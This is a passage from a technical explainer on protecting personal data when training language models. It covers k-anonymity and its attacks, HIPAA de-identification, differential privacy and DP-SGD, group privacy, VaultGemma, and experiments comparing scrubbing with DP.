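Cohen used a dataset from the online learning platform edX to answer defenders of k-anonymity, who had long argued that successful attacks involved data that nobody competent had anonymised. Harvard and MIT wanted to publish records of students on their courses, and a team that included professors of computer science and statistics made the records 5-anonymous. To do this, the team removed about 20% of the students, which left 476,532 in the published data.

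The team had protected several sets of columns separately, such as a student's details and the number of forum posts they made in one course. When Cohen combined the sets, 7.1% of students had unique records. None of the protected sets included level of education or course certificates, although people list both on LinkedIn. Cohen searched LinkedIn for 135 students with distinctive records and matched three, with an estimated confidence of 90% to 95%. All three had failed to complete a course, which their profiles didn't mention. The search required a $119.95 subscription. Harvard and MIT then replaced the dataset with a heavily redacted one.

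Cohen found only three matches, but he searched with a basic account and counted only close matches. Gaps in the original data protected many of the other students, since people who never gave their age or sex are harder to match. Experts can choose the wrong quasi-identifiers, as edX did here.

Cohen's other main attack, downcoding, works even when every column counts as a quasi-identifier. It exploits software that generalises no more than it has to. Suppose such a program can label birth years "1970–74", "1975–79" or "1970s", and it labels two women "1970s". If both had been born in the same half of the decade, it would have used the narrower label. The attacker can therefore infer that one was born in each half, which the table was meant to hide. Cohen proved that for some kinds of data with many columns, this reasoning can recover a large share of the hidden detail.

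Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez reply that downcoding affects only minimal generalisation, which practitioners rarely use because the minimum is hard to compute. They argue that real tools use approximate methods and often suppress or average values, which nobody can reverse. They propose defining k-anonymity by its result, so that an attacker who knows the method and has other data must have at most a 1/k chance of linking any record correctly. A method that downcoding can defeat would fail this test. However, the definition doesn't provide a method that passes, and someone still has to prove that a given method does. *Properties of Effective Information Anonymity Regulations* (2024) notes that nobody yet knows which kinds of data permit downcoding.

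*Exposing Privacy Risks in Anonymizing Clinical Data* (Chhillar, Sutter and colleagues, 2025) has since weakened the claim that practical tools are safe from such reasoning. It attacked the local recoding in ARX, a free program that is popular in medical research. ARX forms one group at a time and makes each as detailed as it can, which reveals where the remaining records can and can't be. Using only the published table, the attack reduced the number of possible original records in vulnerable groups by an average factor of between 7 and 39,000. ARX's developers added a warning to their documentation in August 2025.

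These factors sound worse than they are. Chhillar and colleagues describe a group of four records with three generalised columns, whose ranges contain 25, 50 and 100 values. That allows

$$(25 \times 50 \times 100)^4 \approx 2.4 \times 10^{20}$$

possible originals, and even a 39,000-fold reduction would leave about $6 \times 10^{15}$. The attack shows that the table reveals more than its ranges suggest, but it doesn't name anyone. For most organisations, the errors at edX are the more realistic danger: choosing the wrong columns, and protecting them separately when an attacker can combine them.

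Wide tables make both errors more likely. Defenders of anonymisation had successfully anonymised synthetic data, but *Response to Comment on “Unique in the shopping mall”* (de Montjoye and Pentland, 2016) argues that this data was nothing like modern datasets, which record many details about each person. A table with hundreds of purchases per customer contains so many identifying combinations of purchases that making it k-anonymous can remove most of what a model could learn.

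### HIPAA's two routes

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, gives hospitals, insurers and their contractors two ways to treat data as de-identified. One, Safe Harbor, requires them to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers and full-face photographs. They may keep only the year from dates about a person, and must group ages above 89 into a single category. They may keep the first three digits of a zip code only if more than 20,000 people live in the area those digits cover. They must also not know of any way to identify someone from what remains.

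Under Safe Harbor, an American version of Joan's row would keep her year of birth, sex, part of her zip code, occupation and purchase. Occupation isn't on the list of identifiers to remove. The last item on the list covers any other unique characteristic, but a program that checks each column separately would keep "Pharmacist" because the word isn't unique by itself. Safe Harbor also doesn't require anyone to count how many people share the remaining details.

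The alternative to Safe Harbor is expert determination. Cohen summarises the rule as requiring a person with suitable knowledge and experience to find that the risk of re-identification is "very small" and to document the methods and results. The expert can allow details that Safe Harbor forbids, such as exact admission dates, if other columns are vague enough, and can remove details that Safe Harbor allows. This suits training data better, because a model of hospital stays may need the dates.

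Safe Harbor takes little work to apply and is easy to check, but it uses the same rules for every dataset. Expert determination can be tailored to the dataset, though its quality depends on the expert. Cohen argues that the edX release came close to meeting the expert standard, even though a different law applied to it. The release's creators documented their methods and judged the risk to be "low", which may not be the same as the "very small" risk that the standard requires.

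### What the tools do

| Tool | How it identifies columns | What it changes | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio's table module | Runs text recognisers on the values | Replaces or masks whole columns | No re-identification risk |
| Google Sensitive Data Protection | Detects types of data and free text | Masks, tokenises and generalises | k-anonymity, l-diversity, k-map, δ-presence |
| ARX | The user marks the quasi-identifiers | Generalises, suppresses and averages | k-anonymity and related rules, re-identification risk, lost detail |
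| sdcMicro | The user marks the quasi-identifiers | Recodes, suppresses, averages and adds noise | k-anonymity, risk for each record, lost detail |

ARX has a graphical interface, and Chhillar and colleagues report that the Cancer Registry of Norway chose it as one of its preferred tools for more than 5 million screening records. sdcMicro is an R package mainly for people who publish survey and census data. The shop might use Presidio to find names and phone numbers across many tables and ARX to deal with birth dates and postcodes. It could also replace the real rows with a synthetic table made with differential privacy.

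Two of Google's measures compare the table with the wider population. The first, k-map, counts how many people in that population, including those in the table, share a row's details. Google Cloud gives the example of two survey respondents who are each unique in their table. One is 79 and lives in a zip code with about 20 residents, so she is probably the only person her age there. The other is 42 and lives in a part of Chicago where about 1,000 people are the same age. They look equally exposed under k-anonymity, but only the 79-year-old is easy to find. Google doesn't have the attacker's data, so it estimates the population counts from sources such as the US census.

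The second measure, δ-presence, is for tables where being included is the secret. Suppose a table lists people with a genetic disease, and two of them are 72 and live in the same zip code. Their rows are 2-anonymous, but if only two people of that age live there, anyone who knows either of them learns the diagnosis. Here δ, the share of matching residents who are in the table, is 2 out of 2, or 100%. Removing their ages would lower it to about 2.5%, because roughly 80 people live in that zip code.

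## What differential privacy guarantees and where the guarantee is weak

Differential privacy (DP) limits how much the output of a computation can reveal about one record, even to an attacker who already has all the others. Unlike scrubbing, rewriting and k-anonymity, it doesn't depend on a guess about what an attacker knows or will look for. Such a guess turned out to be wrong for the edX data.

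The limit comes from randomness. In *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, Ted, who blogs about privacy research, gives the example of a researcher who wants to know how many people used illegal drugs last week. Each person flips a coin where the researcher can't see it. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they flip again, and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Drug users then say yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25%, so a "yes" is weak evidence about the person who gave it. The researcher can still estimate the total. If 400 of 1,000 people say yes, about 250 of those yeses came from the second coin. The other 150 came from the roughly 500 people who answered truthfully, so the estimate is 30%.

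### The definition

Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a computation that involves chance, such as a training run. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. $\mathcal{M}$ satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

Adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance δ. In the coin survey, changing one person's true answer changes the probability of a "yes" by a factor of three, or about $e^{1.1}$, so ε is about 1.1 and δ is zero.

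For the shop, $S$ might be all the models that complete "Please ring me on 07700" with Joan's number. If the number appears only in her email, a model trained without that email would get the remaining six digits right about one time in a million. If the shop trains on the email at ε = 1, the chance is at most 2.7 in a million, plus δ.

If the allowance δ (unrelated to δ-presence) is too large, the definition can permit a serious failure. For example, a program that publishes each customer's record in full with probability δ and otherwise does nothing satisfies the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 customers and δ = 1/100,000, it would expose one customer's record on average. Practitioners therefore set δ below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records. *How to DP-fy Your Data* suggests $1/n^{1.1}$, which is about three in a million for 100,000 records. The noise in DP training doesn't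 fail by either publishing a full record or revealing nothing, but the definition alone wouldn't rule out that kind of failure.

Two properties make the definition practical. Further processing of the output cannot weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. The ε values of separate releases also add up, so two DP releases at ε = 1 together satisfy ε = 2, whatever they contain. In contrast, the shop's two 2-anonymous tables each hid what Colin had bought, but together they revealed it.

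### What ε allows an attacker to learn

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether Joan's email was in the training data. Before seeing the model, they think there is a 10% chance, which is odds of 1 to 9. By Bayes' rule, seeing the model multiplies those odds by the ratio between the model's probability with her email and its probability without it. Ignoring δ, DP caps that ratio:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{in}\mid\text{model})}{\Pr(\text{out}\mid\text{model})} \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\frac{\Pr(\text{in})}{\Pr(\text{out})}.$$

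At ε = 1 the odds can rise to 2.7 to 9, or 23%. Larger values of ε allow far more:

| ε | Odds multiply by at most | A 10% suspicion can reach | A 1% suspicion can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 23% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 45% | 6.9% |
| 5 | 148 | 94% | 60% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 99.6% |

These are upper bounds that assume the most revealing output the computation could produce and an attacker who has all the other records, so a real attacker will usually learn much less. However, when δ is above zero, the bounds can fail with some probability, as *Bounds on the Posterior-to-Prior Ratios for Inclusion Belief under Bounded Differential Privacy* (2026) notes about earlier results.

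The table covers guesses about whether Joan's email is present, but guesses about what it contains can shift further. Changing her phone number amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the cap becomes $e^{2\varepsilon}$, or 7.4 at ε = 1. Some guarantees define neighbouring datasets by replacement, which makes the same ε about twice as strong. Reported values of ε are comparable only if they use the same definition of neighbouring datasets.

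DP also doesn't stop an attacker from learning something general from the model that applies to Joan. If the shop's model shows that people who buy blood-pressure monitors often have heart trouble, anyone who knows she bought one can infer that she may have it too, whether or not the shop trained on her email. Pathiraja and Reiter (2026), in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds*, separate this kind of inference from the harm of being in the data. They compare an attacker's odds of learning a sensitive fact when the person is in the data with the odds when the person isn't. The data's owner chooses the largest increase to accept and calculates ε from it. In their example, the owner accepts at most a doubling if the attacker had no reason beforehand to think that participants differed from anyone else. Even for the simpler question in the table,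 limiting the increase to a doubling requires an ε of at most 0.69.

### How DP-SGD trains a model

The standard method for training with DP is DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. For each example, the program computes a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change every parameter to reduce the model's error on that example. DP-SGD limits the size of each gradient and then adds noise. With 100,000 emails, one step would go like this:

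1. Sample a batch. The program includes each email independently with the same small probability, say 1%, so batches contain about 1,000 emails but vary in size.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every email in the batch. Ordinary training needs only their total, which is much quicker to compute.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length $C$. If $C$ is 1 and Joan's email has a gradient of length 4, the program divides it by 4. A gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is.
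4. Add up the clipped gradients and add random Gaussian noise to every number in the total. The noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$, where the noise multiplier $\sigma$ is a setting that the engineers choose.
5. Divide by the expected batch size $B$ and use the result to update the parameters.

Written out, the program computes the update from

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i} \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert / C)} + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right),$$

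where $g_i$ is the gradient of email $i$.

Joan's email can move the total by at most $C$, however strange its contents, and the noise is large enough to hide a movement of that size. But if all 1,000 emails push in the same direction, they can move the total by 1,000 times $C$, which stands out from the noise. The model can therefore learn how customers complain about late parcels without learning one customer's number. DP training needs very large batches because the common signal grows with the batch while the noise stays the same size.

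After the last step, the engineers account for the total privacy cost. Suppose each of 1,000 steps costs ε = 0.01. Simple addition gives ε = 10. A more careful calculation, called advanced composition, uses the fact that the random losses partly cancel. If the engineers accept an extra one-in-a-million addition to δ, the total is

$$\sqrt{2 \times 1{,}000 \times \ln(10^6)} \times 0.01 + 1{,}000 \times 0.01 \times (e^{0.01}-1) \approx 1.8.$$

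Modern accounting software tracks the whole distribution of the privacy loss and usually gets an even lower figure. It also lowers the figure to account for the random sampling in step 1, because an attacker can't tell which training steps used Joan's email.

The separate gradients take a lot of memory and time. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium, a model with only 355 million parameters, on the Enron emails with DP. Even at that size, GPU memory limited the training to the last two layers and the output layer.

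### One customer, 200 emails

So far a "record" has been one email. Suppose a property manager who buys appliances for rented flats has written to the shop 200 times. If the privacy unit (what the guarantee protects) is a single email, DP compares training on all 200 of her emails with training on 199 of them. Those 199 still contain her name, her signature and the addresses of her flats, so she can learn almost nothing about her own privacy from the comparison.

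A user-level guarantee compares training on all of a customer's emails with training on none of them. To provide it, the shop has to limit each customer's contribution. The simplest way is to keep at most ten emails from each customer and train at ε = 0.1 per email, with a smaller δ, so that the guarantee for all ten together is ε = 1. The shop would then discard 190 of the property manager's emails and two of Joan's 12. Keeping only one email from each customer would require less noise per email but leave far less text to learn from. *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes a better way to account for several emails per user, and reports that the method's inventors suggest setting the limit at the median number of emails per user.

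The shop could instead sample customers at each step, combine each customer's gradients and clip the combined gradient. This often works better, especially when customers' emails differ a lot, but the usual software libraries don't offer it.

Emails between several people make the limit harder to apply. If the shop assigns each email only to its sender, the guarantee for Joan doesn't cover what other people wrote to her. If it counts each email against everyone who sent or received it, keeping one email uses up part of several people's limits. One algorithm chooses emails in rounds. Each person proposes the emails they most want to keep, up to their remaining limit, and the algorithm keeps an email only if everyone on it has proposed it.

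In practice a "user" is an account, so if Joan has two accounts, her protection weakens from ε = 1 to ε = 2. The unit can be larger, such as all of a hospital's patients, but fine-tuning a language model with DP typically takes at least tens of thousands of units, and few datasets cover that many hospitals.

### The people a text is about

Neil has never written to the shop. His name and number are in the data because his sister Joan included them in her email. User-level DP protects the people who supplied the data, and Neil benefits only because his details are in Joan's contribution. Attributing emails to their recipients wouldn't help him, since he didn't receive this one.

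Brown and colleagues found a real case in the Enron emails, where an employee sent his wife's social security number to a colleague to arrange insurance. His wife was neither the sender nor the recipient. They also describe a woman, Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Deleting Alice's messages leaves Bob's reply, which asks about custody of her children. Deleting that whole conversation leaves another, in which Bob tells Charlie about the divorce. Removing any single message, conversation or user would still leave the divorce in the data.

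Brown and colleagues use cases like these to argue that language doesn't divide neatly into the units that DP needs. A word or sentence is too small to contain most secrets, while everything one user wrote includes text that isn't secret and leaves out what other people wrote about that user's secrets. People care about protecting the secret itself. But to do that directly, software would have to recognise every passage that reveals the secret, including Bob's question about custody, and DP is attractive because it doesn't have to recognise what is private.

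Brown and colleagues object to telling people that DP keeps their secrets safe. Their argument doesn't show that the mathematical guarantee is false. They accept that training with DP is better for users than training without it, and that DP protects a search history well, since one person writes it and nobody else repeats it. *How to DP-fy Your Data* largely agrees and calls a secret-level guarantee unrealistic at present. It adds that if a family's medical news appears in five users' data, the guarantee for that news is weaker but still exists.

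### How the guarantee weakens for shared secrets

The loss of protection follows from applying the definition repeatedly. Let $p_0$ be the probability of some outcome, such as a model that reveals Neil's number, when the number is in $k$ users' data. Let $p_1$ be the probability after removing one of those users, and so on down to $p_k$, when none of them remain. Each removal changes one unit, so

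$$p_0 \le e^{\varepsilon}p_1 + \delta \le e^{\varepsilon}(e^{\varepsilon}p_2 + \delta) + \delta = e^{2\varepsilon}p_2 + (1 + e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta.$$

Continuing to $k$ gives

$$p_0 \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,p_k + \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta.$$

The guarantee for a secret that appears in $k$ units therefore weakens to $k\varepsilon$, and δ grows almost as fast as the odds factor. *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) states this result, which specialists call group privacy.

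Suppose Neil takes in parcels for his street, and 40 neighbours have given the shop his number. The table shows the limits at ε = 1. The last column shows how often the best possible attacker, starting from even odds, would correctly guess whether the $k$ users were in the data. That column assumes the whole training run reveals as much as a single release with Gaussian noise, at δ = 1/100,000.

| Users with the number in their emails | ε for the group | Odds multiply by at most | δ multiplies by | Best attacker is right |
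|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 2 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 61% |
| 5 | 5 | 148 | 86 | 75% |
| 40 | 40 | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | Over 99.99% |

With 40 users, the δ term alone exceeds 1 unless the original δ was below about 7 × 10⁻¹⁸. A bound above 1 rules nothing out, because no probability can exceed 1.

The last column uses a more exact measure from *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which points out that ε and δ can't fully describe how privacy declines for groups. A single number μ measures how easily an attacker can tell two datasets apart, and for $k$ units it becomes exactly $k\mu$. For five users, the best attacker would still be wrong a quarter of the time, though an odds factor of 148 suggests much weaker protection. For 40 users, almost no protection remains by either measure.

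This follows from how DP lets a model learn anything. The shop wants its model to learn facts that appear in many customers' emails, such as which courier it uses, and the training program doesn't distinguish those facts from Neil's number repeated in 40 emails. A secret also doesn't become less private because more people know it. Brown and colleagues mention the Panama papers, which about 300 journalists discussed in confidence for a year before publication. No sensible value of $k$ therefore marks the point where information stops being sensitive.

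### Choosing ε

*How to DP-fy Your Data* sorts guarantees into three tiers, assuming that the unit is a user or that each user contributes only one example:

| Tier | ε | Formal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 1 | Strong |
| 2 | Up to 10 | Reasonable |
| 3 | Above 10 | Weak or none |

The guide considers the first tier achievable for tables and small language models, but not yet for large ones trained on text with DP, so most work falls into the second. "Reasonable" overstates the protection at the top of that tier, where ε = 10 allows an attacker's odds to rise 22,026-fold, and the guide itself later calls that value "formally almost vacuous". It recommends removing identifiers and testing the model with attacks in the second tier, and treats both as essential in the third.

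A high ε can still protect a secret that is hard to guess. If a model that never saw Joan's email has a one-in-a-million chance of producing her number, training on the email can raise that chance to at most 0.3% at ε = 8 and 2.2% at ε = 10, plus δ in each case. But if an attacker only has to choose among 100 candidates, the guarantee at these values of ε allows the attacker to choose correctly almost every time. The formal guarantee at ε = 8 or 10 therefore protects a long random number from extraction much better than it hides whether someone is a patient.

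### Guarantees that the software doesn't deliver

The calculated ε applies only if the program meets the assumptions used to calculate it. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, calls the common ways of violating these assumptions "privacy hazards". *How to DP-fy Your Data* describes three that matter for language models.

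The most common mismatch between the privacy calculation and the actual training is in how emails are sampled. Accounting software usually calculates ε as if each email entered each batch independently at random. Most training programs instead shuffle the emails and work through them in fixed-size batches, because this is faster. Every email then appears exactly once in each pass, which removes some of the uncertainty that the calculation relies on. The true ε can be up to four times the calculated one, so a run reported as ε = 2 might have ε = 8, which raises the odds factor from 7.4 to 2,981. Researchers often accept this shortcut when comparing algorithms, but the guide advises against it for real user data.

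Another fault comes from packing, where a program joins short texts into one long sequence to avoid wasting computation. If the program then clips one gradient per sequence, the guarantee covers sequences, not emails. Packing can also cut Joan's email in two, so it counts as two units. If the model can use words from one packed email when predicting words in the next, each email also affects the gradients of its neighbours. The guide recommends turning packing off when using standard DP software.

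Some layers mix examples in a similar way. Batch normalisation rescales the numbers inside a network using their average over the whole batch. Joan's email shifts that average and so changes the other emails' gradients, but clipping limits only her own. The same can happen in mixture-of-experts models, which are built from alternative blocks like those in Privacy Filter. If each block has a maximum capacity and Joan's email fills one, tokens from other emails skip it. Terms in the training loss that spread tokens evenly across the blocks also make one email's gradient depend on the rest.

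These faults can occur without an error message, and the resulting model may still work well. An organisation can therefore easily publish an ε that its model doesn't satisfy, which is one reason to audit models with planted test records.

### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is a language model with one billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP and released in September 2025. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as the earlier Gemma 2, with some personal information already filtered out. Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's AI chips, with an average of about 518,000 sequences per batch. Google sampled each batch at random, padded or trimmed it to a fixed size, and calculated the privacy loss for this sampling method.

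The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled documents from some sources up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts as a separate privacy unit. Under the group privacy calculation, text that occurs in seven sequences is protected only at ε = 14, which corresponds to a change in odds of up to a factor of 1.2 million. At 13 sequences, the δ term exceeds 1 and the guarantee provides no protection.

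In *VaultGemma*, the blog post that announced the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that the model has therefore essentially not learned any fact that appeared in only one sequence, but can generally supply a fact that appeared in many. They add that a user-level guarantee would be better for data with a clear link to users, which web pages mostly lack.

DP cost the model a good deal of ability. The table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of two models trained without DP:

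| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google says VaultGemma is about as useful as a non-private model from about five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and different training recipe. However, DP would be expected to cause a large loss on trivia, because it makes facts that few documents mention hard to learn, whether they are private or public. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured how much of what each model wrote was factually correct. On scientific topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, it did better than GPT-2 (43.2% against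 27.7%) but worse than Gemma 3 (51.9%).

To test for memorisation, Google took about a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each and checked whether it produced the next 50. The model produced no exact or near-exact copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model had produced some. This is good evidence that the model does not memorise text that occurs once. But the guarantee is weakest for heavily repeated passages, and a sample drawn evenly across the sources will contain few of them.

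Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, tested 14,460 such passages, each of which occurs at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them word for word, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B and 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%. It also correctly completed a SHA-1 hash, which it could not plausibly have produced by chance.

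Diwan and colleagues couldn't check whether Google had trained on these passages, or how often. But the result doesn't contradict the guarantee, because a passage in five sequences has ε = 10, which is weak enough that a model could still memorise it. DP seems to have reduced copying by about 30%, although Gemma 2 2B is also larger, and larger models tend to memorise more.

No larger model trained from scratch with DP seems to have followed VaultGemma. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* still used it as its example of DP pre-training in September 2026. Other recent work adds DP only when fine-tuning an existing model, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) did for a code-completion model. The shop would probably do the same, since it has far too few emails to train a language model from scratch. Its guarantee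 would then cover the emails but not any personal data the original model had memorised from the web.

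## The argument for using both, and the objections

*How to DP-fy Your Data* recommends scrubbing the data even when an organisation plans to train with DP. The argument has three premises:

1. Scrubbing alone does not ensure privacy.
2. DP alone has gaps. It protects shared secrets less well, its guarantee means little at high ε, and a faulty program may not deliver the guarantee at all.
3. Scrubbing text and tables is easy and takes little computing power.

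The guide therefore recommends both removing identifiers and using DP. It also mentions that DP is hard to explain to non-specialists. A manager who can't interpret ε = 8 will still understand that phone numbers were removed from the training data.

These premises don't quite establish the conclusion. Scrubbing also has to cover some of the gaps that DP leaves, because using both would hardly be better than using one if they failed on the same identifiers. The resulting model also has to be good enough to be worth training.

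### All four combinations in one experiment

The main evidence comes from a 2023 experiment by Lukas and colleagues, although the model they used was already old. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They trained one version without protection, one with DP at ε = 8, one on scrubbed text, and one with DP on scrubbed text. The scrubber combined Presidio with the Flair tagger and replaced 21 kinds of identifier with the same mask.

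| | Unprotected | DP | Scrubbed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new text | 9 (14 with generated identifiers masked) | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Identifiers extracted (recall) | 23% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Identifiers reconstructed | 18% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Right identifier inferred from 100 candidates | 70% | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| Membership inference (AUC) | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.5 |

AUC is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to a random training sentence than to a random sentence from elsewhere, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random.

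Scrubbing and differential privacy (DP) stopped different attacks. Scrubbing removed the identifiers but left the rest of each sentence, so an attacker could still usually tell which sentences the model had trained on. With DP, that attack did no better than chance, but an attacker choosing among 100 candidate identifiers still picked the right one eight times as often as by guessing. Against every attack, using both worked as well as the better method alone.

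As theory predicts, the only identifiers extracted from the DP models were ones repeated in the training data. The unprotected models sometimes revealed identifiers that occurred only once. Even for repeated identifiers, DP reduced leakage to about a tenth of what it was without DP.

The zeros in the scrubbed columns cover only identifiers that the taggers found at least once. Lukas and colleagues had no large hand-labelled dataset, so they used the same taggers to scrub the text and to list the identifiers that an attack could recover. If the taggers missed a name everywhere, it stayed in the training text, and the model could have reproduced it without anyone counting a leak. Names that the taggers found in one sentence and missed in another were on the list, so the zeros do cover those. But Lukas and colleagues cite a test in which taggers found only 77% of identifiers, or 84% to 93% after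 training on hand-labelled examples, and their experiment can't show whether a model leaks the identifiers that taggers miss entirely.

Later comparisons have often treated scrubbing and DP as rivals. *PATCH* (2025) lists them as separate baselines and combines DP only with its own method, which alters the parts of a trained model responsible for leaks. Li, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-PBE*, also tested them separately. They used the same collection of court cases but a model about nine times larger, Llama-2 7B:

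| | Unprotected | Scrubbed | DP, ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 7.53 | 14.01 | 8.02 |
| Successful extraction | 24.2% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Membership inference (AUC), four attacks | 0.95–0.98 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.49–0.51 |

Here scrubbing let some identifiers through. Part of the remaining 3% to 4% is probably guesswork, since in a related test Llama-2 completed 2.6% of locations correctly before any fine-tuning. The membership results agree with those from 2023 and are good evidence that scrubbing alone is not enough.

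Both experiments also show that a high ε is a poor measure of actual leakage. At ε = 8, the guarantee would allow an attacker to pick the right identifier from 100 candidates almost every time, but the measured rate was 8%. The guide is right that the guarantee is weak at this level, but the noise still provided most of the protection the organisation would want, at least against these attacks.

### DP against other defences on newer models

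In January 2026, Szep and colleagues compared DP with three other defences on newer models, but did not include scrubbing. The models learned to write follow-up plans from German hospital discharge summaries. The attacker gave them the text before a name, plus the name's first letter.

One alternative, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of texts to train a fine-tuned model to prefer the one with the names masked. Another, unlearning, trains the model to give chosen names a lower probability. The table shows results for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The task score measures how closely the plans resemble the real ones.

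| Training | Task score, 1B | Correct names, 1B | Task score, 8B | Correct names, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.52 | 25 | 0.40 | 83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.71 | 91 | 0.74 | 48 |
| DP, ε = 6 | 0.70 | 30 | 0.72 | 50 |
| Unlearning | 0.67 | 31 | 0.64 | 51 |
| DPO | 0.71 | 31 | 0.70 | 3 |

In the small model, DP cut the number of correct names to roughly what the model could guess before seeing any records. But the figure of 91 came from an unusually leaky run. Over several runs, ordinary fine-tuning averaged 46 correct names and DP averaged 27.

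The large model got 83 names right before fine-tuning, so most of the 50 could be guesses too, which would explain why DP seems to have had no effect on it. DP limits what the hospital's records add to the model, but neither DP nor scrubbing the records can stop it from guessing a common German surname. DPO did stop it, because it trained the model to withhold names in general.

DPO and unlearning need labelled examples of names, but DP doesn't. The remaining defence, which penalised the small model for predicting labelled names during fine-tuning, backfired badly. That model produced 6,841 correct names, although only 142 were distinct.

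Szep and colleagues also applied DPO to a small model trained with DP. The combination gave 34 correct names, slightly more than either method alone, and had a lower task score than both. When they sampled 32 answers to each prompt without the first-letter hint, they counted 107 correct names, compared with 91 for DP and 42 for DPO. Combining defences therefore doesn't always help. DP and DPO both affect the same parameters, and Szep and colleagues suspect that training with DP limits what DPO can change afterwards. Scrubbing changes the text before training, so it is less likely to interfere with DP in this way, and Lukas and colleagues saw no sign that it did.

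### Forty copies of Neil's number

Neil's phone number appeared in the emails of 40 neighbours, which weakened a guarantee of ε = 1 to ε = 40. Suppose the shop first scrubs the emails with a detector that finds 95% of phone numbers. If each miss is an independent accident, the expected number of copies left is

$$40 \times 0.05 = 2.$$

There is a 13% chance that no copies remain and about a 5% chance that five or more do. With two copies, the guarantee for Neil's number is ε = 2. Ignoring δ, an attacker who starts from even odds could be right at most 88% of the time. That limit falls to about 61% if the whole training run reveals only as much as a single release with Gaussian noise. With all 40 copies, the best possible attacker would almost always be right.

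But perhaps Neil wrote his number as "07700 nine-double-oh 388" on a card he put through every door, and the neighbours copied it. If the detector doesn't recognise that format, all 40 copies stay in the training data and scrubbing hasn't protected him.

Either way, scrubbing doesn't improve the ε that the shop can publish. The accounting software calculates ε from the amount of noise, the sampling rate and the number of steps, and never looks at what the emails contain. Let $f$ be a scrubber that processes each email separately. If $D$ and $D'$ differ by one email, then $f(D)$ and $f(D')$ also differ by one email at most, so

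$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(f(D)) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(f(D')) \in S] + \delta.$$

This is the original guarantee with the same ε. To claim ε = 2 for Neil's number, the shop would have to prove that at most two copies remain. A benchmark recall figure doesn't prove anything about one particular number.

The actual risk can still fall a great deal. If the scrubber removes all 40 copies, the model can't learn the number from the emails, which is better protection than any practical ε provides. Scrubbing does nothing for a copy it misses, but DP gives every copy some protection.

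A scrubber that compares emails with each other can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the shop masks any number that occurs in two customers' emails, to help people like Neil. If only Joan and one other customer mention a certain number, removing Joan's email unmasks it in the other customer's email. The two datasets now differ in two emails, and the calculated ε no longer covers the difference. Numbered pseudonyms can have a larger effect, because removing one email may change the numbering in every later one. Fixed patterns and detectors trained on other data avoid this problem.

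The same problem affects a suggestion by Lukas and colleagues to scrub only the identifiers that DP protects poorly, such as those that occur many times, so that more of the text survives. This is sensible, but it requires counting occurrences across all the emails, and the counts depend on each customer's data. A shop that wanted to keep its formal guarantee would have to make the counting differentially private as well.

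### Do the costs add up?

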